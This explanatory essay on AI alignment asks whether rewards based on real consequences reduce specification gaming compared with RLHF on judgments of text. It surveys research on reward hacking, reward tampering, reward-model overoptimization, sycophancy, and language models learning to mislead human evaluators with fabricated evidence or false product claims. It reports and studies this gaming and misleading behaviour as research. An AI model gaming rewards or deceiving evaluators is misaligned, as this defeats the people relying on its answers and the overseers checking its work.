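# Does feedback from real consequences reduce specification gaming compared with training on judgments of text?

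## The question and the terms it needs

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robotic arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is fairly difficult, the arm flipped it over, which left the bottom face high enough to earn the reward.

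Language models also game their objectives, which often depend on people's judgments of text. It seems plausible that feedback from real consequences would leave less room for this. For example, a language model could write instructions for repairing a broken water pump, with people rating the instructions and training making highly rated ones more likely. Alternatively, a robot could work on the pump itself and earn a reward when the pump runs. Instructions that name the wrong valve can still get a high rating if they sound thorough, because nobody tries them out. The robot gains nothing by sounding thorough, but it can bypass the safety cut-out so that the pump runs during the test and burns out the same afternoon. In both cases there is a gap between what the owner wants and what earns the reward. The question is whether that gap is smaller, or harder to exploit, when the reward depends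 on the pump running.

The intended objective is what the owner wants, a pump that works and keeps working. The proxy reward is the measurable stand-in that training maximizes, which is the rating for the language model and the running motor for the robot. Many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", and the two terms are synonyms here, although usage in the field is inconsistent. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates them and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.

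Most of the systems discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward for the result, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70 °F. The thermostat observes the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds it settles on heating when the room is cold and stopping when it is warm, because that brings more reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Training changes the policy so that whatever raises the reward becomes more frequent, regardless of how it does so.

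A policy can also go wrong under a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that keep their skills in a new situation but use them for a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Suppose that every pump in the robot's training had a blown fuse. "Replace the fuse" and "repair the pump" would then earn identical rewards, and the reward would be correct each time. A robot that had learned the narrower goal would respond to a cracked seal by skillfully replacing a good fuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same failure in a coin-collecting game, where the agent learned to run to the end of the level instead. A better reward can close a loophole that a policy is gaming, but no reward can separate two goals that never diverge in training, so goal misgeneralization has to be addressed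 with more varied training, such as pumps with different faults.

### From action to reward

Training uses a policy's action to change the policy in four steps. In execution, the action has an effect, such as a motor turning or staying still. Measurement records part of that effect, for example as a current reading or a camera image. In scoring, a short program, a learned model or a person converts the record into a number. In the update, the learning algorithm makes actions that led to high numbers more likely.

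*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly divides the process that produces the reward into a mechanism that collects sensory data and an implemented reward function that takes the data as input. It also separates the intended reward from the observed reward, the number that reaches the agent. Gaming requires these two to differ, which can happen at any step before the update.

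Measurement can fail because a machine can check the state of the world only through imperfect perception. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and could earn that reward by closing its eyes. Scoring can fail even when measurement is perfect. In another example from the paper, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans well and rewards it for using bleach, so the robot pours bleach down the drain. The Lego arm is another example of a scoring failure. Its reward came from a physical state, the height of one face of a block, but that height was the wrong thing to score.

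Execution in a simulator can fail too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a flaw in the simulated physics. Simulator exploitation is behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator is wrong. It is one cause of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the physical world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes the idea precise by defining a model of the world as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

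A policy with enough access can also change the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewiring the current sensor on the pump. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering and distinguish it from gaming a reward function that the agent leaves intact.

Text-only training scores a response without carrying out what it proposes, so the only record is the text itself. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model to score higher. Lambert lists three differences from ordinary reinforcement learning. A learned model supplies the reward, one score usually covers the whole response, and there are no state transitions, because each prompt comes from a dataset and the completion has no influence on the next prompt. Trainers usually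 add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting behaviour.

When the policy's output is executed, choosing the wrong valve has real consequences. But those consequences still reach the policy only as a number, and somebody has to choose the sensor and write the rule that turns its readings into that number. Feedback from consequences therefore removes errors from the reader's guess about what would happen, but errors of measurement and scoring remain.

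### Two meanings of "closed-loop"

Engineers call training closed-loop when the policy acts and the world responds, and open-loop when the policy works from recorded inputs that its actions cannot change. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses "closed-loop" for driving in which a model's actions influence its future observations. This definition concerns the model's inputs, but many readers also take the term to describe feedback, meaning that the reward depends on what the actions bring about. The two properties are easy to confuse because they often occur together. For example, *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) writes the closed-loop objective as a sum of rewards over the states that the policy's own actions produce, which combines both.

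*CLEAR* (2026) has both properties. It trains a model to drive in the CARLA simulator, where the model's driving determines what it sees next. The reward is progress along the route, scaled down by soft penalties. Colliding or running a red light adds a hard penalty and ends the run.

A reward can come from consequences while the model's inputs stay fixed, as in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark. In its first version, the model plans once from recorded observations, and a simulation determines the plan's outcome. The score combines collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress, and Yang and colleagues report that developers use it directly as a reward. The model never sees the views its plan would lead to. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that this is also true of the second version, which adds views rendered in advance near the human driver's path.

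The opposite combination occurs in imitation learning. In DAgger, the student policy drives, a teacher labels the states it reaches with the right action, and the student learns from the labels. The student's mistakes change what it sees next, but no one computes a reward from them. By contrast, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a driving model on camera views rendered along an expert's trajectories, so the model's own steering does not change what it sees in training. Its failures only affect how many scenes of each kind the researchers generate for the next round. Their results also show that an outcome score can improve for a bad reason. The training data paired each scene in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle with a matching scene that had no pedestrian. When the researchers removed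 the matching scenes, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944 because the model now braked indiscriminately.

Ordinary RLHF on single responses has neither property. A chatbot that talks with a user over many turns and is rewarded according to a judge's opinion of its wording would have changing inputs but a text-only reward.

Inputs that respond to the policy expose it to its own errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that open-loop evaluation scores a policy on the states an expert visited, while closed-loop evaluation scores it on the states it brings about itself. Practice on such states should mainly improve competence, and perhaps reduce goal misgeneralization, since the policy meets more varied situations. But whether a false but pleasing instruction still earns reward depends on how the reward is computed. If a closed-loop system behaves better, the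 improvement may therefore have nothing to do with gaming.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

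J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy gives reward only for the attic, and another gives reward for the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom | True reward |
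|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point while the owner loses one. The proxy for attic and bedroom never reverses the owner's order, either among these three policies or among all eight combinations of rooms, though it sometimes gives two policies the same score when the owner prefers one of them.

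This safety is lost if the robot can choose at random, because a worse policy can then score higher on the proxy. For example, a policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, averages 0.6 on both the attic-and-bedroom proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Over the set of all policies, including those that randomize, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them is constant and so rates all policies equally. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each reward multiplied by the expected (discounted) number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Expected reward is therefore linear in these visit counts. When two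 linear functions point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, and a policy can take that step if its probabilities can be adjusted freely. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because those sets also leave room for small steps in every direction.

When the set of policies is finite, however, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on a single line.

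The main theorem holds however the environment behaves and wherever the reward comes from, so it applies to a running pump as well as to a rating. Unless the sensor reading orders every possible repair exactly as the owner would, some way of raising the reading makes the repair worse. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that feedback from consequences eliminates gaming. It also doesn't show how often gaming occurs. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of reward functions as hackable even if the only reversal in their rankings involves behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing agent solving climate change.

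Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that is easier to use in experiments. They start from a base policy, which is an ordinary pattern of behaviour such as typical human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reasonable proxy must correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking has occurred if optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed correlates with short commutes while the cars drive normally, but the correlation breaks down when a policy is trained to increase speed. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose control, and in RLHF. Gaming therefore occurs under both simulated outcomes and judgments of text, but these findings don't establish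 where it is more common.

### Why incident counts cannot settle it

Comparing robotics with language models would require knowing how often specification gaming occurs in each. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples, partly from existing lists and partly from contributions by other researchers. Such a collection can't show how often gaming occurs, because people don't submit the training runs in which nothing went wrong. For language models, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds a weak positive signal for reward hacking in the two studies it reviews. It says the key uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

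Even reliable counts of specification gaming would be hard to interpret, because the systems differ in other ways besides feedback, including capability. A robot may game its specification less often only because it is less skilled. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole, while a poorer one would miss it and stay closer to the intended solution. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with deliberately flawed rewards for traffic control, COVID response, blood-glucose monitoring and a video game. According to *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), more capable agents, with larger models or more training steps, exploited the flaws better and ended with lower true reward.

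Optimization pressure also affects whether specification gaming shows up. Skalse and colleagues describe how proxy and true reward typically rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A run that stops before the collapse appears free of gaming. *CLEAR* scaled its simulated training to 100 million samples in roughly six days, while a physical arm that has to reset its blocks after each attempt collects far fewer. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

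Another factor is the range of actions the agent can take. Amodei and colleagues expect a workable hack to become more likely as the agent and its available strategies become more complex. A language model with access to a command line can use far more strategies than a gripper above a table.

Differences in detection and reporting distort the counts further. Anyone who watches the video can see that the arm flipped the block, but only a mechanic would notice that a fluent paragraph names the wrong valve. Amodei and colleagues warn that hacks inside a larger system often go unnoticed. A sliding robot is also entertaining to watch, which probably makes it more likely to be listed, whereas a company whose product misleads its customers has less reason to publish the failure. These distortions do not all bias the counts in the same direction, so we cannot tell whether a raw count makes robots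 or language models look better than they are.

A fair comparison changes the source of the feedback and holds the rest fixed. In the pump example, the same language model, from the same starting point, might write instructions for the same set of faults in two training runs. In one run, raters score the text. In the other, a technician follows the text to the letter and a sensor reports whether the pump runs. Both runs get the same number of updates or move the same distance from the starting policy. Engineers inspect the pumps repaired under each set of instructions a month after the repair. This inspection serves as the ground-truth reward because it measures the true state of the task and neither run trained on it. The engineers can then count each run's false positives, which are failures that the training reward scored as successes, and check whether the true result fell below that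 of the untrained model. Experiments in which people rate advice before or after seeing its consequences come close to this design.

The test should use the kinds of fault that appeared in training. A failure that appears only on unfamiliar pumps may be goal misgeneralization, so it should not be attributed to the reward.

Two things are hard to match between the runs. The first is the number of updates. Outcomes cost more to collect than ratings, so on equal budgets the run with the technician gets fewer updates, and fewer updates tend to mean less gaming whatever the feedback. Giving both runs the same number of updates avoids that problem but costs more, and it answers a slightly different question from the one a developer with a fixed budget would ask. The second is the set of ways to earn the reward. When the reward depends on a technician and a sensor, the model can earn it by writing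 instructions that tell the technician to bridge the cut-out, which does not improve a rating unless the rater happens to like it. An experimenter can let both runs use the same words but cannot make those words affect the reward in the same ways, so any measured difference will include the effect of this mismatch.

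## Training on ratings of text

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. For each prompt the model writes two answers, and a person marks the better one. In the pump example, a rater might compare two sets of repair instructions and choose the one that seems clearer and more complete. The developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a reward model to them, usually a language model modified to output a single number. They assume that a rater's choice between answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x depends only on the difference between the two scores:

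P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts an even split between answers with equal scores. If one answer scores a point higher, the model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it. Fitting adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The score therefore measures how often raters would choose an answer, so an answer that fools most of them gets a high score.

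In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to score higher on new prompts. Raters usually take no part in this stage. The objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty, which is β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy π₀. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known closed form of the optimum, though their β is the inverse of the one here:

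π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

At the optimum, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities sum to one. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

Suppose the starting model writes plain, correct instructions 95% of the time and thorough-sounding instructions that name the wrong valve 5% of the time. If 60% of raters prefer the wrong version, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the share of wrong instructions rises from 5% to only 7%. With β = 0.1, the same mild preference raises it to 75%.

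If 60% of raters had preferred the correct version, the same training with β = 0.1 would have cut the share of wrong instructions to about 0.1%. Whether an instruction is correct affects the result only through the raters' choices. The KL penalty penalizes a move towards an error that raters like as much as an equally large move towards a correct answer. It gives some protection against errors that the starting model almost never makes, because multiplying a tiny probability often leaves it small.

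### When the reward model is wrong

The pump calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. A real reward model is fitted to a limited sample and makes errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized against such an imperfect model. Human labels were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they fitted smaller proxy reward models to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

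The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In the researchers' formula, the coefficient a describes the early gains and b describes how strongly they reverse. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

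One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows three of the answers that best-of-n selected.

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy fails in the tornado example. The gold model scored the pothole, a wrong answer, above the sponge, which shows a limit of the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

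They give two reasons why the proxy and gold scores diverge. First, selecting answers with high proxy scores partly selects for answers that the reward model overrates by chance, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score predicts. Under ordinary assumptions about noise, this alone would not make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that the reward model is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

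Gold scores were better when the proxy was larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not exploit the proxy more, whereas the more capable agents that Pan and colleagues tested did. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

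Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

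However, a flawed proxy does not always produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers perfectly, so the errors don't change which answers are selected. The effect of a proxy's errors depends on whether they favour the answers that optimization selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly concludes that performance depends on the proxy's accuracy among the best answers. The exponential formula suggests the same, since high-scoring answers gain the most probability.

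Training on a proxy reward can also harm a policy while its KL divergence from the starting model is still small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

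### How a preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's false belief, such as a pump owner's belief that the inlet valve is stuck when the problem is actually a cracked seal. Shapira and colleagues used the closed-form optimum to work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic.

The starting model's possible answers can be sorted into those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones, weighting each answer by its starting probability. RLHF makes agreement more frequent exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimization is weak, this happens if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is strong, the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few very highly rated agreeing answers can increase sycophancy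 even if correcting answers score better on average. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief initially changes very little.

The reward gap depends on how raters choose between agreeing and correcting answers. Their preference can be measured by the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind. If this average is positive and the preference formula can represent the raters' choices exactly, the reward model will score agreement higher on average. If the formula can't represent them exactly, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the misfit.

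A reward model can favour correction even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs, because strong objections to a few bad answers can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the rest. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it by 98 to 2 in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement are then about −0.21, so the reward model favours correction.

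Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received the higher average reward. The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. These results support the link between reward and behaviour, while the link between raters' choices and reward rests on the proof.

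Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀)).

Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that yields the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum among those no more sycophantic than the starting model. They do not test it, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a policy might learn to evade. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, which the raters may not have known.

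Whether feedback from consequences would help depends on why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters share the user's misconception, while others find agreement more supportive. Watching the pump fail after someone replaces the valve would correct the first group's misconception. It might not change the second group's ratings, because they weren't judging whether the advice worked.

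### Do people get worse at spotting errors?

A policy that games a reward model might still produce answers that people easily recognise as bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such gaming also misleads human evaluators. In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B against a reward model fitted to human evaluations of such arguments, and separately against one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The other task was programming, where the researchers didn't have enough human evaluations, so they rewarded a different 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two simplest tests of each program.

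Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own test cases. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three settings, but correctness barely improved. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

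| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. The reward for programming came from running code, so that result shows that a narrow check of outcomes can also produce errors that people miss. It is not evidence about ratings of text.

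Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness, meaning the right answer or a pass on every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the first half of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models had scored the arguments without seeing the passage, so they could not recognise a right answer. The policy had seen only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question, so it usually could not learn to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information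 too.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, supplying the full passage, a newer language model and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the proxy reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it cannot fully explain the gaming. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

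The original numbers are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The repeat experiment is still useful for comparing kinds of feedback, because much of the improvement came from giving the policy and the reward model the passage, without anyone acting on an answer or observing a result.

### Repairing the judge during training

The simplest fix is to collect new preferences as the policy changes and refit the reward model. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an improvement of b·d·log k over a single round, so each additional round helps less than the last. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated refitting slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

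Another fix is to show the judge an argument against each answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the same Gemini model on mathematics problems with different rewards. In one version, a weaker Gemini model read each solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. In another, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer. In a third, a critic argued against the solution before the weaker model judged it.

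With the judge alone, accuracy soon began to fall while the reward kept rising. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with the answer checker. The critic also kept the judge accurate for much longer. This is close to a controlled comparison of judged text with checked answers, and the checker did better. But the judge could in principle have seen every error, so it lacked skill rather than access to consequences. In early trials, the critics also gamed the judge by writing at length, winning almost every exchange until the researchers limited their word count.

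Counselling and fiction have no answer key. For such tasks, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps the preference reward model and updates a list of penalties during training. Every five steps, a separate language model checks 32 recent responses and their scores for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and proposes a penalty for at most one new habit. Another model checks every response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The method drops a penalty when no sampled response triggers it.

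The researchers trained a model for 200 steps on each task and measured quality with outside benchmarks. The counselling benchmark is scored from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling, best and final | Creative writing, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Penalties reduced such habits but did not eliminate them. At the end of counselling training, the average reply showed fewer than two of the listed habits with penalties, compared with more than four without them. The most common habits persisted at low rates despite the penalties. These counts include only habits the method had found. Language models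 also scored both benchmarks, so the improvement was measured by judgments of text, although two other judge models gave similar results for counselling.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known habits, then trained a new policy. Quality again rose and then fell as the reward climbed, mostly through new habits. The old and new reward models were 78.5% and 78.6% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so this test did not predict the drop in quality.

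In a further experiment, the policy held conversations with a simulated patient, and each reply affected what the patient wrote next. The reward model still scored only the wording of the policy's replies. Quality declined as before, and some of the same habits returned. Interacting with a patient who responded to the policy did not prevent gaming while the reward was still a judgment of text.

### What a reader of the text cannot see

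Someone who rates instructions for repairing a pump can't tell from the text, however carefully they read it, whether the pump has a cracked seal, whether its owner will misread a step, or whether the repair will last a month. Carrying out the instructions would reveal these facts, and showing raters a simulated outcome might reveal some of them.

Other errors are visible in the text, but the evaluator lacks the time, skill or background to catch them. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes for a long passage, and Kenton and colleagues' judge was weaker than the model it judged. Real consequences can expose such errors, but so can giving the evaluator more time, the full source or a good critic.

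Raters can prefer length, a confident tone or a familiar opening even when they know the results. If two sets of instructions both fix a pump, a rater who has watched both repairs may still prefer the longer set. A reward based only on whether the pump runs would leave out that preference, but it would also leave out clarity and courtesy, which the owner may value. A short story has no similar separate result to measure, because the reader's response is most of what the writer is trying to achieve.

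The fitted reward model would also have errors even with better labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, every label agreed with the gold model by construction, yet the proxy and gold scores still diverged. If developers replaced raters' choices with records of which repairs had worked and fitted a reward model to those records, a policy could find instructions that the reward model overrated. To avoid this, developers would have to score each new set of instructions by carrying it out, which would require one repair per answer.

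## Rating advice before or after its consequences

Carrying out every set of instructions is expensive, but a rater could at least wait to learn how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", tested this idea on language models that advise shoppers. The outcomes that raters learned about were simulated. Among experiments on language models, this one comes closest to the fair comparison described earlier, because it changed what the rater knew when giving feedback and kept the starting models and training methods the same.

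### Foresight and hindsight

People who rate advice as soon as they receive it have to guess where it will lead. Liang and colleagues call the benefit they expect the foresight value. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let s be a possible state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution. EU(s, z) is the average benefit to the user if s is true and the user acts on z. It adds up the rewards over the next N steps and gives later rewards less weight. Then

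foresight value = Σₛ b(s | z) · EU(s, z),

where b(s | z) is the probability that the user assigns to s after the conversation. Hindsight value replaces this belief with W(s), the probability according to a world model, meaning a model that predicts outcomes. The world model has not seen the conversation.

hindsight value = Σₛ W(s) · EU(s, z)

The assistant's words still affect the hindsight value by influencing what the user buys, but they can't change how well a particular purchase turns out.

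Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant says that nothing fits, the shopper leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant claims that one set has 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it, the shopper buys that set. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the hindsight value is −1 if the world model is accurate. Foresight feedback therefore rewards a false claim that hindsight feedback penalizes.

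The rater also has to wait long enough for the important consequences to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater observes N steps, the estimated difference in value between two policies can be wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount factor, the share of its weight that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. Every extra step of observation multiplies the bound by γ. If a step is a day and γ = 0.9, thirty days of observation cut the bound to about 4% of its initial size. With γ = 0.99, which suits a pump owner who cares almost as much about next month as about today, 74% of it remains. The bound covers only what happens after the rater stops watching, so errors in a simulated outcome come on top of it.

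### The shopping experiment

The researchers generated products in ten categories, such as televisions and refrigerators. Each product had a price and eight attributes, each described as present, absent or unspecified. In each scenario, a shopper chose among three products and had one requirement, such as 8K resolution. Some shoppers also wanted the cheapest suitable product. Only the assistant could see the attributes, so the shopper had to ask about them before buying a product or leaving.

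Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the shopper, and the smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B played the assistants. The shopper gave feedback by consulting assistants at two stores and picking the better service. With immediate feedback, the shopper made this choice before learning anything about the purchase. With partial hindsight, the shopper first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. With full hindsight, which the researchers call oracle hindsight, the shopper also learned about the other products.

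The researchers trained each assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons and tested it on 1,200 new scenarios. Their two main training methods were PPO, which uses a reward model, and DPO, which does not.

The measure of success was the shopper's true utility, which is 0 for no purchase and −1 for a product without the required feature. A suitable product scores 1 if the shopper doesn't mind the price. Otherwise it scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one scenario the shopper wanted the cheapest 8K television. Sets A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K, while set B ($1,010) had no stated resolution. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the shopper that B had 8K, and the shopper bought it. This purchase scores −1 if B is counted as unsuitable. An assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended C, which scores 1,438/1,438 = 1. Buying A would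 have scored 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

The first version of *RLHS* (2025) gives results for Llama-2-7B under all three kinds of feedback. The satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback in training | PPO: rating | PPO: true utility | DPO: rating | DPO: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Full hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

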